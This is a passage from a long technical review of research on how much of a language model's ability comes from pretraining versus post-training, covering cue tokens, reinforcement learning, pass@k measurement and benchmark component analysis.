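In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a score for each possible next token. They retrained only the output layer of base Llama 2 models to imitate Llama 2-Chat, the post-trained version. Because the earlier layers stayed the same, they call whatever the output layer learned this way superficial.

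| Test and model size | Base model | New output layer only | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model's answers are truthful and informative. On average, the new output layer recovered 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 58% on GSM8K. It recovered all of the improvement on tests of safety and toxicity. LIMA's examples did much worse in the same comparison. They raised the smaller model's GSM8K score to only 5.8% and made its replies more toxic.

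In one example, the model with the new output layer was asked for the total cost of some pastries. It set out the right steps but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, while Llama 2-Chat got the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on deeper changes. That is plausible, but their experiment shows only that changing one layer wasn't enough. The base model might have been able to do the sum if something earlier in its processing had prompted it to.

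### Elicitation as a middle position

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training open models, takes a position between the two sides in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025). He argues that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. He compares this to a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains most of its speed from changes to the aerodynamics. His team raised the average score of the model OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48 without changing most of its pretraining.

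Lambert still thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong. Post-training can get a model to write out long chains of reasoning, which raises its scores on hard tests, and he doesn't regard that as a matter of style.

Lambert's account is weaker support for the claim that post-training adds little than it seems, because he counts mid-training as part of post-training, and some of the gains he describes may come from mid-training. He also points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, but the number of problems understates how much training is involved. Lambert admits that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. If researchers start from that assumption, hardly any result could count against elicitation.

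*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that pretraining sets the ceiling on performance, because post-training can't elicit a capability the model never acquired. That reason is true by the definition of elicitation, but the argument also assumes that post-training only elicits existing capabilities, and that assumption needs evidence.

### Measuring adaptation by the length of a program

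Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the dispute has lasted because nobody defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They replace both with the length of a computer program:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, if the program can also use a model's weights θ

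The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task. A program that solved 90% of school word problems from scratch would probably be very long, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. If it could use a good model's weights, it might need only a prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many useful tasks, the program must be long without the model but can be short with it.

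No one can calculate the shortest possible program, so they looked for short ones that work. Each result is therefore an upper limit. They tried three kinds of program:

- Some contain a compressed prompt with a few examples. One version comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, a 2023 paper that got base models to follow instructions without changing any weights.
- Others contain compressed training examples, and fine-tune the model on them when they run.
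- The longest contain extra weights to add to the model.

They count the script and its data, but not standard software libraries.

The main experiments used SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, all taken after the first stage of pretraining and before mid-training. Without a program, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs hardly improved on that. For translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

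The Olmo 3 32B result is good evidence for the origin claim because the first stage used mostly natural text and left out question-and-answer data. The 545 bytes are very unlikely to have taught the model school mathematics, so it must have learned most of what it needed from that text. However, the Olmo team had used benchmarks to choose the mixture.

SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis less well. The best GSM8K score the researchers got from the pretrained model was 58.4%. The program that achieved it was about 6 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the model itself if each of its 3 billion weights takes up 16 bits. A change that large is not superficial in any ordinary sense. The post-trained model scored much higher, at 82.8%.

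With post-trained models, making a program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly helped. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it far easier to reach. They add that the post-training data for both model families included GSM8K training questions, which may explain part of the effect.

They also use their definition to answer earlier critics. The definition includes a target score, so it allows for Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that higher scores take more data. They see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what an output layer can pick up, as Chen and colleagues do. When they retrained that layer, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate.

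A weakness of the definition is that it ignores how long a program runs. A script that generated mathematics problems and used them for reinforcement learning might be only a few kilobytes long, even if it trained the model for months. The change would count as superficial however much the model had learned, because program length measures how much information people have to supply, which can be much less than the model gains from practice.

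### Two tokens in place of reinforcement learning

One very small change is to choose how the model's answer begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supply the first two tokens of an answer, which they call a cue, and let the base model write the rest. The cue contains no worked example or instruction to reason, and the model's weights stay the same.

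They find a cue in two steps, without using any correct answers:

1. They list the 20 openings that the model is most likely to produce, averaged over 100 practice problems.
2. For each opening, they sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems and choose the opening whose answers agree most.

They measure agreement with entropy, as Chung and Kim did for vocabulary, but calculate it from the share of the 16 samples that give each answer. The entropy is 0 bits if all 16 agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers, and 4 bits if they all differ.

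The cue chosen for Olmo-3-7B is a full stop, a blank line, and then "Okay". It starts with a full stop because the prompt ends without one, and the base model often begins by finishing the sentence. Among 500 openings tested separately, this cue scored within 1.1 points of the best.

The next table compares the base model with a version that the Allen Institute for AI trained from it by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning first. MATH-500 and the three tests after GSM8K use competition problems, and HumanEval tests programming. All scores are for single attempts.

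| Test | Base model | Base model with cue | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 60.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% | 59.5% | 66.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 35.2% |
| HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 68.5% |

On MATH-500, a two-token cue raised the score as much as reinforcement learning did. The base model's 42% without the cue was a poor measure of what it could do, because it often gave an answer with no working or kept writing more instructions instead of answering.

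The cue worked less well on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, it recovered only about half of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and the trained model also scored higher than the cued one on AMC and OlympiadBench. So reinforcement learning did more than teach this model to start with the right word.

For Qwen3-14B, the cue is the word "Alright" followed by a comma. It raised the MATH-500 score from 72.2% to 86.6%, compared with 86.8% after reinforcement learning, and roughly matched reinforcement learning on the harder mathematics tests too. But Wang and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning model themselves, for only 300 steps on 7,500 problems, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, and longer training might have produced higher scores.

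### What reinforcement learning changed

The chance that a model begins with a certain opening and then reaches a particular answer is the chance of the opening multiplied by the chance of the answer given that opening. Reinforcement learning could raise either one. It raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and largely agreed after that.

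Wang and colleagues then had one version of Olmo-3-7B write the opening and the other continue it. These are the scores on MATH-500:

| Opening written by | Continued by base model | Continued by trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained model | 77.7% | 75.1% |

On MATH-500, the score depends almost entirely on which model wrote the opening of the answer. This is the study's strongest evidence because it directly separates the two explanations. Reinforcement learning improved how this model begins an answer and did almost nothing for what comes next. The study does not report the same test for the AIME, where the cue left a gap that better continuations might explain.

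In the 300-step runs, the cue alone matched about 100 steps of training for Olmo-3-7B and 50 for Qwen3-14B. Further training with the cue added little.

The cue raised the average length of Olmo-3-7B's answers from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but the extra length alone does not seem to explain the higher scores. Some other openings produced answers twice as long as the cued ones and scored below the base model with no cue. The cue also kept its advantage when Wang and colleagues cut off all answers at the same length, from 1,000 tokens upwards. Without the cue, the model needed a majority vote over nine attempts, using 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one cued answer.

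Openings also affect safety. With no cue, 27% of Olmo-3-7B's replies to unsafe requests were harmful. The reasoning cue reduced this to 0.2% without making the model refuse more harmless requests. "Okay" and a comma with no blank line raised the harmful share to 42%. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a shallow change can account for much of a model's safety training.

### Why "Okay" works

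In Olmo 3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are worked solutions written by other models, begin with "Okay". To test whether such associations give a cue its effect, Wang and colleagues took Olmo-3-7B from the end of pretraining and trained it on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens of mid-training text. The first version was unchanged. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. The third made the same change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short quizzes. The scores are for MATH-500, and each cue word follows a full stop and a blank line.

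| Mid-training text | No cue | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8% | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| "Chicken" for "okay" | 23.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |
| Also "Okay," for "Question:" | 26.7% | 0.2% | 40.1% |

Before the edit, a model that had to start its output with "Chicken" responded to an algebra problem by inventing a puzzle about chicken nuggets. Afterwards, it solved the problem. When the same edit was applied to all 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, the model scored 76.9% with "Chicken", compared with 18.2% for the model trained on the unedited data. In the last version of the text, "Okay" came before quiz questions, so the model wrote a new question instead of an answer.

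A similar edit also worked for instructions. After "step by step" was replaced with "duck duck goose" in the training text, "Think duck duck goose" scored 16.5%, about the same as "Think step by step" at 14.9%. A prompt may therefore improve a score because of the text it appeared with in training, not only because of its meaning.

These experiments show that training data can turn an arbitrary word into a cue for reasoning. They changed only the words around the solutions in the training text, so they don't show where the ability to reason came from.

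Other results in the study suggest that both pretraining and mid-training contributed. "Okay" already improved scores before mid-training, and it still worked after the researchers removed the word from the mid-training text. "Hmm" opens only 13 of 148,607 synthetic traces, but as a cue it did nearly as well as "Okay". Those associations probably came from pretraining, which uses mostly natural text.

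With the "Okay" cue, Olmo-3-7B scored 31.9% after 10 billion tokens of mid-training and 75.4% after the full 100 billion. Some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which had barely begun to fall in the shorter run. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of synthetic traces in SmolLM3's training text from 0.55% to 10%, keeping the total amount of text the same, its score with the cue rose from 19.3% to 25.1%. The synthetic traces evidently supplied part of what the cue draws out, so a cue's success can't show that a model learned to reason from natural text alone.

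Cues don't work on every model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MATH-500 with the same prompt, and none of the openings that Wang and colleagues tested raised its score above 2%. With four worked examples in the prompt it reached 18.7%, and adding a cue lowered that score. Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning also does little for Llama models. This would make sense if reinforcement learning often works by promoting openings that already lead to good reasoning.

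Even for Olmo-3-7B, a cue does not raise the score as much as full post-training does. The Allen Institute's fully post-trained versions, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think, scored 92.1% and 96.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.9% for the base model with its cue. Adding a cue to the post-trained versions changed their scores by less than two points.

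## Can reinforcement learning create abilities the base model lacked?

On the 2024 AIME, a two-token cue recovered only about half of what Olmo-3-7B gained from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have produced the rest by making the model more reliable at reasoning it could already do occasionally, or by teaching it to solve problems the base model could not solve at all. A single attempt at each problem can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers give the base model dozens or hundreds of attempts and check whether it ever succeeds.

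### How a model learns from checkable rewards

Most research on this question uses rewards that a program can check. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
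2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. It does not check the reasoning.
3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward, r_i, with the rewards of the whole group: A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive A become more likely and answers with a negative A become less likely. Then it moves on to other problems.

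If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts gets at least one right answer in only about 8% of groups of eight.

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model has produced, so a problem it never solves provides no training signal. This is the basis of the argument that reinforcement learning only reweights what a model can already do.

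### Counting what a model can solve in k attempts

Pass@k is the usual measure of what a model can do with repeated attempts. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 64 of them all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so pass@64 is about 96%. The model will therefore usually fail this problem in a test that allows one attempt, even though it is very likely to solve it within 64.

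Two models with the same average accuracy on a benchmark can have very different pass@k scores. If a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, its average accuracy is 5% and its pass@64 is 96%. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others also averages 5%, but its pass@64 is only 5%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually sample n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. They then average this quantity over all the problems:

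1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, then 56 of the 120 possible choices contain none, and the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Treating the observed 20% as the true success rate would be simpler and would give 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Unlike the formula above, which is unbiased, this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

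When k is large, a model can also succeed by guessing. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked numbers at random would get about 6% of the problems right within 64 attempts and 64% within 1,024. A model can also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Luck matters much less in programming, because the code has to pass a whole set of tests.

### The case that reinforcement learning only reweights

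Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested mathematics, programming and problems with images. After reinforcement learning, the models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and kept another 821 for testing. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256:

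| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9%, 67.2% | 10.2%, 69.1% | 34.5%, 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1%, 66.3% | 25.1%, 68.3% | 74.4%, 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6%, 65.3% | 27.1%, 66.6% | 75.4%, 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5%, 64.3% | 28.3%, 63.9% | 76.3%, 95.4% |

On the held-out problems, pass@1 nearly tripled while pass@256 fell by about 5 points. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find and often reduces the range of problems it can solve.

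The evidence that training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve is stronger than the evidence that training narrowed it. The first 150 steps produced most of the held-out gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. After that, accuracy kept rising quickly on the training problems but barely rose on the held-out problems, so the model was probably overfitting to the small training set. Yue and colleagues also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms. With three of them, pass@256 on the held-out problems was level with the base model's or slightly above it.

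Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem on the 2024 AIME. The reinforcement-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved those 19 and four more. Random guessing would also get about 19 problems right in that many attempts, so the comparison depends on whether the models' reasoning was sound.

To check this, they removed the 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing out any reasoning, then read its solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model produced at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly. On GSM8K, it produced one for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had solved. The programming results followed the same pattern, although the starting models there had already had some post-training.

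Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked only at 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B appeared to have learned to solve. The model's single most likely answer to each was wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, which solved all 29 at least once. Its pass@k was 23.5% for one attempt, 78% for eight and 97% for 32.

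This is a clear example of reweighting, but the test was unlikely to show anything else, because GSM8K problems are elementary and the model was already specialised in mathematics.

Du and colleagues also found that a short run of reinforcement learning on a different Qwen model mostly taught it to mark its final answer in the required format. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when they counted only correct answers in that format, but changed much less when they ignored format. After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Longer training evidently improved the model's reasoning too, but this test doesn't show whether the original model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

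The researchers in these studies did not know exactly what the base models had learned from. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by pretraining new models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters. The training text combined mathematical documents with sets of problems and solutions written by other models. Each set had a recognisable format. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are programs, with a different style in each set, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose.

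Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on GSM8K's training problems. Afterward, the models wrote nearly all their answers in the format of a single pretraining dataset. Before this training, 62% of one small model's answers followed the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% followed TinyGSM's. During training, the model soon came to use TinyGSM's format almost exclusively, and its accuracy rose. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model came to use that format instead and ended up less accurate. So reinforcement learning amplified patterns from pretraining, but not always the most accurate one.

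For a small model pretrained on all three sets, pass@64 on GSM8K had fallen slightly by the end of reinforcement learning, as the reweighting account predicts. Other results fit that account less well. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems alone, a larger model pretrained on the same sets scored 43.8% on the harder MATH-500, up from 33.4%. Its pass@64 on recent AIME problems also improved, although with 64 attempts some correct answers may be lucky guesses.

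The changes that reinforcement learning makes can be few but important. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recovered 35% of Qwen3-4B's gain on AIME problems with an opening cue alone. They recovered 90.5% by using the trained model's preferred token at about 4% of positions.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to reinforcement learning. They also tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The fine-tuned model did better than its base model at every k they tried. Post-training can therefore add abilities by copying them from another model, even if reinforcement learning only reweights outputs the base model could already produce.

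### The case that it can add abilities

*ProRL* (2025) argues that the length of training matters. It presents evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning lets models solve some problems that their base models could not solve even with extensive sampling, according to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026).

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) first trained models on separate functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to apply one function to the result of the other, and what they learned carried over to new settings. This suggests that a model can learn to solve a problem when it has the parts of a solution but has never seen them put together.

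Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan and colleagues started with a large pretrained model. Ordinary text contains many examples of people doing one operation and then another, so pretraining may already have taught the model to combine functions. Reinforcement learning might then have strengthened a general tendency the model already had.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the training that comes before it. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. Starting from each copy, they tried reinforcement learning alone, fine-tuning on worked solutions alone, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to 18%. From 10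 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning also raised pass@32. After fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen solutions to the same problems during fine-tuning, so it had little left to discover.

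These results don't show that the base model was unable to solve the problems, because 32 attempts are too few. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, its pass@32 is 28%, but its pass@1,024 is almost 100%. The results for the earliest copies also somewhat overstate the benefit of training, because some training runs on copies from between 4 and 10 billion tokens produced no improvement, and Bansal and colleagues report the ones that worked.

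The quick progress also doesn't show how much a model can learn from natural text. The pretraining data came from the mixture the Olmo team had used to mid-train OLMo 2, and a fifth of it was mathematics, nearly all synthetic.

Abdulsalam and colleagues have clearer evidence, because they knew exactly what was in their base model's training data. They invented a system of 20 symbols with rules for replacing one symbol with a string of others. If b can become dff, for example, then dff can contract back to b. They pretrained a small transformer on sequences in which every step applied one rule.

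They then gave the model long strings, each grown from a single symbol, and rewarded it for contracting each string back to that symbol. Answers could contain at most 256 tokens. At the lowest of five difficulty levels, the model could finish within this limit by applying one rule at a time. At higher levels that method took too many tokens, so the model needed a shortcut.

Within 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of the 16 problems at the first level, three at the second, one at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at all five levels within 16 attempts.

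The researchers could see how the model did this because they could check every step against the rules. It had learned to combine several contractions into one step. For example, it could turn bae directly into a, instead of first applying ae → c and then bc → a. The pretraining data contained no combined steps, and the reward did not require steps to be valid. After about 12,500 rounds of training, combined steps became more common than single-rule steps.

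Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a model by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own successful answers. It improved faster at first, then stopped improving, and it used many more invalid shortcuts. This method trains the model to reproduce every step of a successful answer, including any invalid step that did no harm. GRPO also uses the failed answers, so a step that is more common in failures than in successes becomes less likely.

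The base model failed partly because of the limit on answer length. It had already learned the individual rules, and with longer answers it might have solved some of the harder problems step by step. Reinforcement learning added a faster procedure that made these problems solvable under the test's conditions.

The same thing happened in Qwen3-4B, a much larger model pretrained on ordinary data. The task was to simplify logic circuits. The researchers first fine-tuned the model to remove one part of a circuit at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that fitted the length limit, but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem.

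Every success on these longer problems used at least one valid shortcut. The researchers also tested for a shortcut that training had never demonstrated or required, and the model used it correctly on seven of the nine circuits. They had given the logical operations unfamiliar names to make it harder for the model to recall simplifications from pretraining, but it may still have recalled some, because the underlying rules of logic are common in textbooks.

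### Why both sides can be right

In practice, whether reinforcement learning created an ability depends on whether the base model would produce a correct answer in a feasible number of attempts. The limit on attempts matters because a language model gives every possible next token some probability, so every correct answer already has a probability above zero in the base model. In that sense, reinforcement learning can only reweight answers the base model could already produce, but the same is true of a model with random weights, which has no useful abilities.

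Reinforcement learning can enable a model to regularly solve problems that were out of reach, even if it only reweights what the model already does so that familiar steps become more reliable. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time. The whole solution will then succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the whole solution will succeed 35% of the time.

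Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested when reinforcement learning creates abilities the base model lacked. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. These models sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

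The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models on problems of different lengths. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever lengths they used for training. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both at those lengths and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest improvement was 42%.

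Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do when they practised on problems just beyond their pretraining. Practice on problems they could already solve mostly made them more consistent, and much harder problems gave them too few successes to learn from. Zhang and colleagues argue that studies of ordinary mathematics and programming tend to find only reweighting because pretraining already covers these subjects well. New synthetic tasks leave more room for improvement.

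This explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning adds to the best models of 2026. Yue and colleagues studied open models from 2025, and their longest run on the 2,000 Omni-MATH problems lasted 450 steps. Developers now use far more training and a wider range of tasks, some of which are probably just beyond what their base models can do. The experiments that show new abilities most clearly use small models or artificial tasks, so they show that reinforcement learning can create new abilities but not how often it does.

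### Three starting points for reinforcement learning

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the base model can already do. The framework uses two measurements. The first, full-solution support, is whether the model produces complete correct solutions within a feasible number of attempts. The other, primitive coverage, is whether it can carry out each step of a solution when someone tells it which step to do. Together they give three regimes:

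| Regime | Complete solutions | Individual steps | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | The model sometimes produces them | Reliable | Large gain at pass@1, little change at high k |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or absent | Reliable | Can teach new combinations, if some attempts succeed |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or absent | At least one is missing or unreliable | Little or none until other training supplies the missing step |

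Most of Yue and colleagues' results fit the amplification regime, and Yuan and colleagues' experiment fits the composition-limited regime. If a subject is filtered out of the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, the model would plausibly be acquisition-limited on questions that depend on the missing facts.

Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns 82134 into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one F and one G.

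Qu fine-tuned three small models on different combinations of examples, then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows pass@64 on 150 new problems before and after the reinforcement learning. "Mixed examples" are worked problems that use both operations.

| Earlier fine-tuning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
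| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 3.3% to 37.6% | 2.0% to 24.2% | 9.3% to 55.1% |
| F and G separately | 0% to 0% | 0% to 50.0% | 0% to 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 18.0% to 48.2% | 63.3% to 99.1% | 7.3% to 32.2% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 89.3% to 100% | 98.7% to 99.8% | 53.3% to 97.1% |

After separate training on F and G, all three models could perform either operation almost perfectly, but none solved a mixed test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning at this stage did not help the two Qwen models. After training on 100 mixed examples, they solved a few test problems, and reinforcement learning then helped them solve many more.

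Gemma looks like an exception, because it rose from 0% to 50% after learning F and G separately. Qu checked the 2,000 problems used for reinforcement learning and found that Gemma had solved six of them at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. A pass@64 of zero on a small test set therefore can't prove that a model has no chance of success.

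The experiment supports Qu's first measurement, counting complete solutions, much better than the second, testing individual steps. Models trained on F and then 300 mixed examples still failed when asked to perform G by itself, so a test of individual steps would put them in the acquisition-limited regime. But they sometimes used G correctly within a longer solution, and reinforcement learning improved them substantially. Qu acknowledges that the results don't yet show that testing individual steps improves predictions beyond counting complete solutions. Deciding what the individual steps are would also be much harder in real mathematics.

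### How new abilities depend on earlier training

Reinforcement learning can give a model a new ability that still depends on pretraining. If a base model has two skills but can't combine them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, but the model would not have learned this without already having both skills. Such a result is evidence against the claim that post-training adds little, but it is consistent with the claim that the underlying skills came from pretraining.

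Abdulsalam and colleagues showed this dependence by changing how often contractions followed one another in their pretraining data. Models that had seen few such sequences never reliably developed shortcuts during reinforcement learning. Another model saw about as many contractions in total as a more successful one, but fewer in a row, and it developed far fewer shortcuts. The model needed practice at carrying out steps one after another, as well as examples of the individual steps.

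Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence on pretraining data when they changed the setting of their word problems, for example from a zoo to a school. They varied the share of pretraining data that consisted of simple problems in the new setting, then used that setting for half of the reinforcement learning problems. When the share was zero or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' reasoning to the new setting. When it was 1%, the models learned to solve even problems with 20 operations in that setting.

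This gives developers a reason to use mid-training to prepare models for reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues added a mid-training stage with problems similar to those they later used for reinforcement learning, and reduced the amount of reinforcement learning to keep total compute the same. This combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

Bansal and colleagues found something similar with competition mathematics, where direct reinforcement learning had worked less well than it did on GSM8K. Increasing the model from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters raised its score before reinforcement learning but did not increase the gain from it. Keeping the smaller model and adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to its pretraining data made the gain substantially larger.

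If mid-training works this way, some of its benefit appears only after reinforcement learning, when the model can build on solutions that mid-training made slightly more likely. The base model's score misses this benefit, and when the finished model is compared with its base, all of that improvement would appear to come from post-training. Qu therefore suggests choosing mid-training data for how well it prepares a model to learn, as well as for the score it produces immediately.

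These experiments show that reinforcement learning needs something to build on, but not that it has to come from people's ordinary writing. Zhang and colleagues and Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained their small models entirely on artificial data, Qu taught F and G through fine-tuning, and the mathematics Bansal and colleagues used was mostly synthetic.

In 2026, AI models produced computer-checked proofs of open problems, which shows that models can find answers that were not in their training data. It is still unclear which stage of training the ability came from, because a new proof may combine techniques from pretraining with ways of searching and checking that the model learned later.

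## What do patterns across many benchmarks show about the source of ability?

Developers of leading models seldom publish the comparisons that would show which stage of training produced an ability, but they publish many benchmark scores, and the patterns in those scores may offer a clue. If developers taught each skill separately, we might expect a model's strength at one skill to be largely unrelated to its strength at another.

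### Reducing a table of scores to components

The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises this table with a few weighted sums of the columns, called components. The first component accounts for as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the models' scores differ. The second is uncorrelated with the first and accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variance.

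Suppose four models take a mathematics test and a coding test:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Average | Mathematics minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 70 | 20 |

Here the first component is proportional to the average and the second to the difference. Each test has a variance of 500, so the total is 1,000. The first component accounts for 800 of this, or 80%, and the second for the other 20%. Suppose one developer made A and later C, while another made B and later D. The first component then separates the newer models from the older ones, and the second the two developers.

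If every pair among p benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

In the example, p is 2 and r is 0.6, which gives 80% again. A large first component therefore adds little to what Wu and colleagues also found, that models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on the others.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

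In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the research group Epoch AI applied PCA to its database of scores, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component, which Epoch AI calls general capability, accounts for about half of the variance. Its twelve largest weights lie between 0.19 and 0.30, so no single subject dominates.

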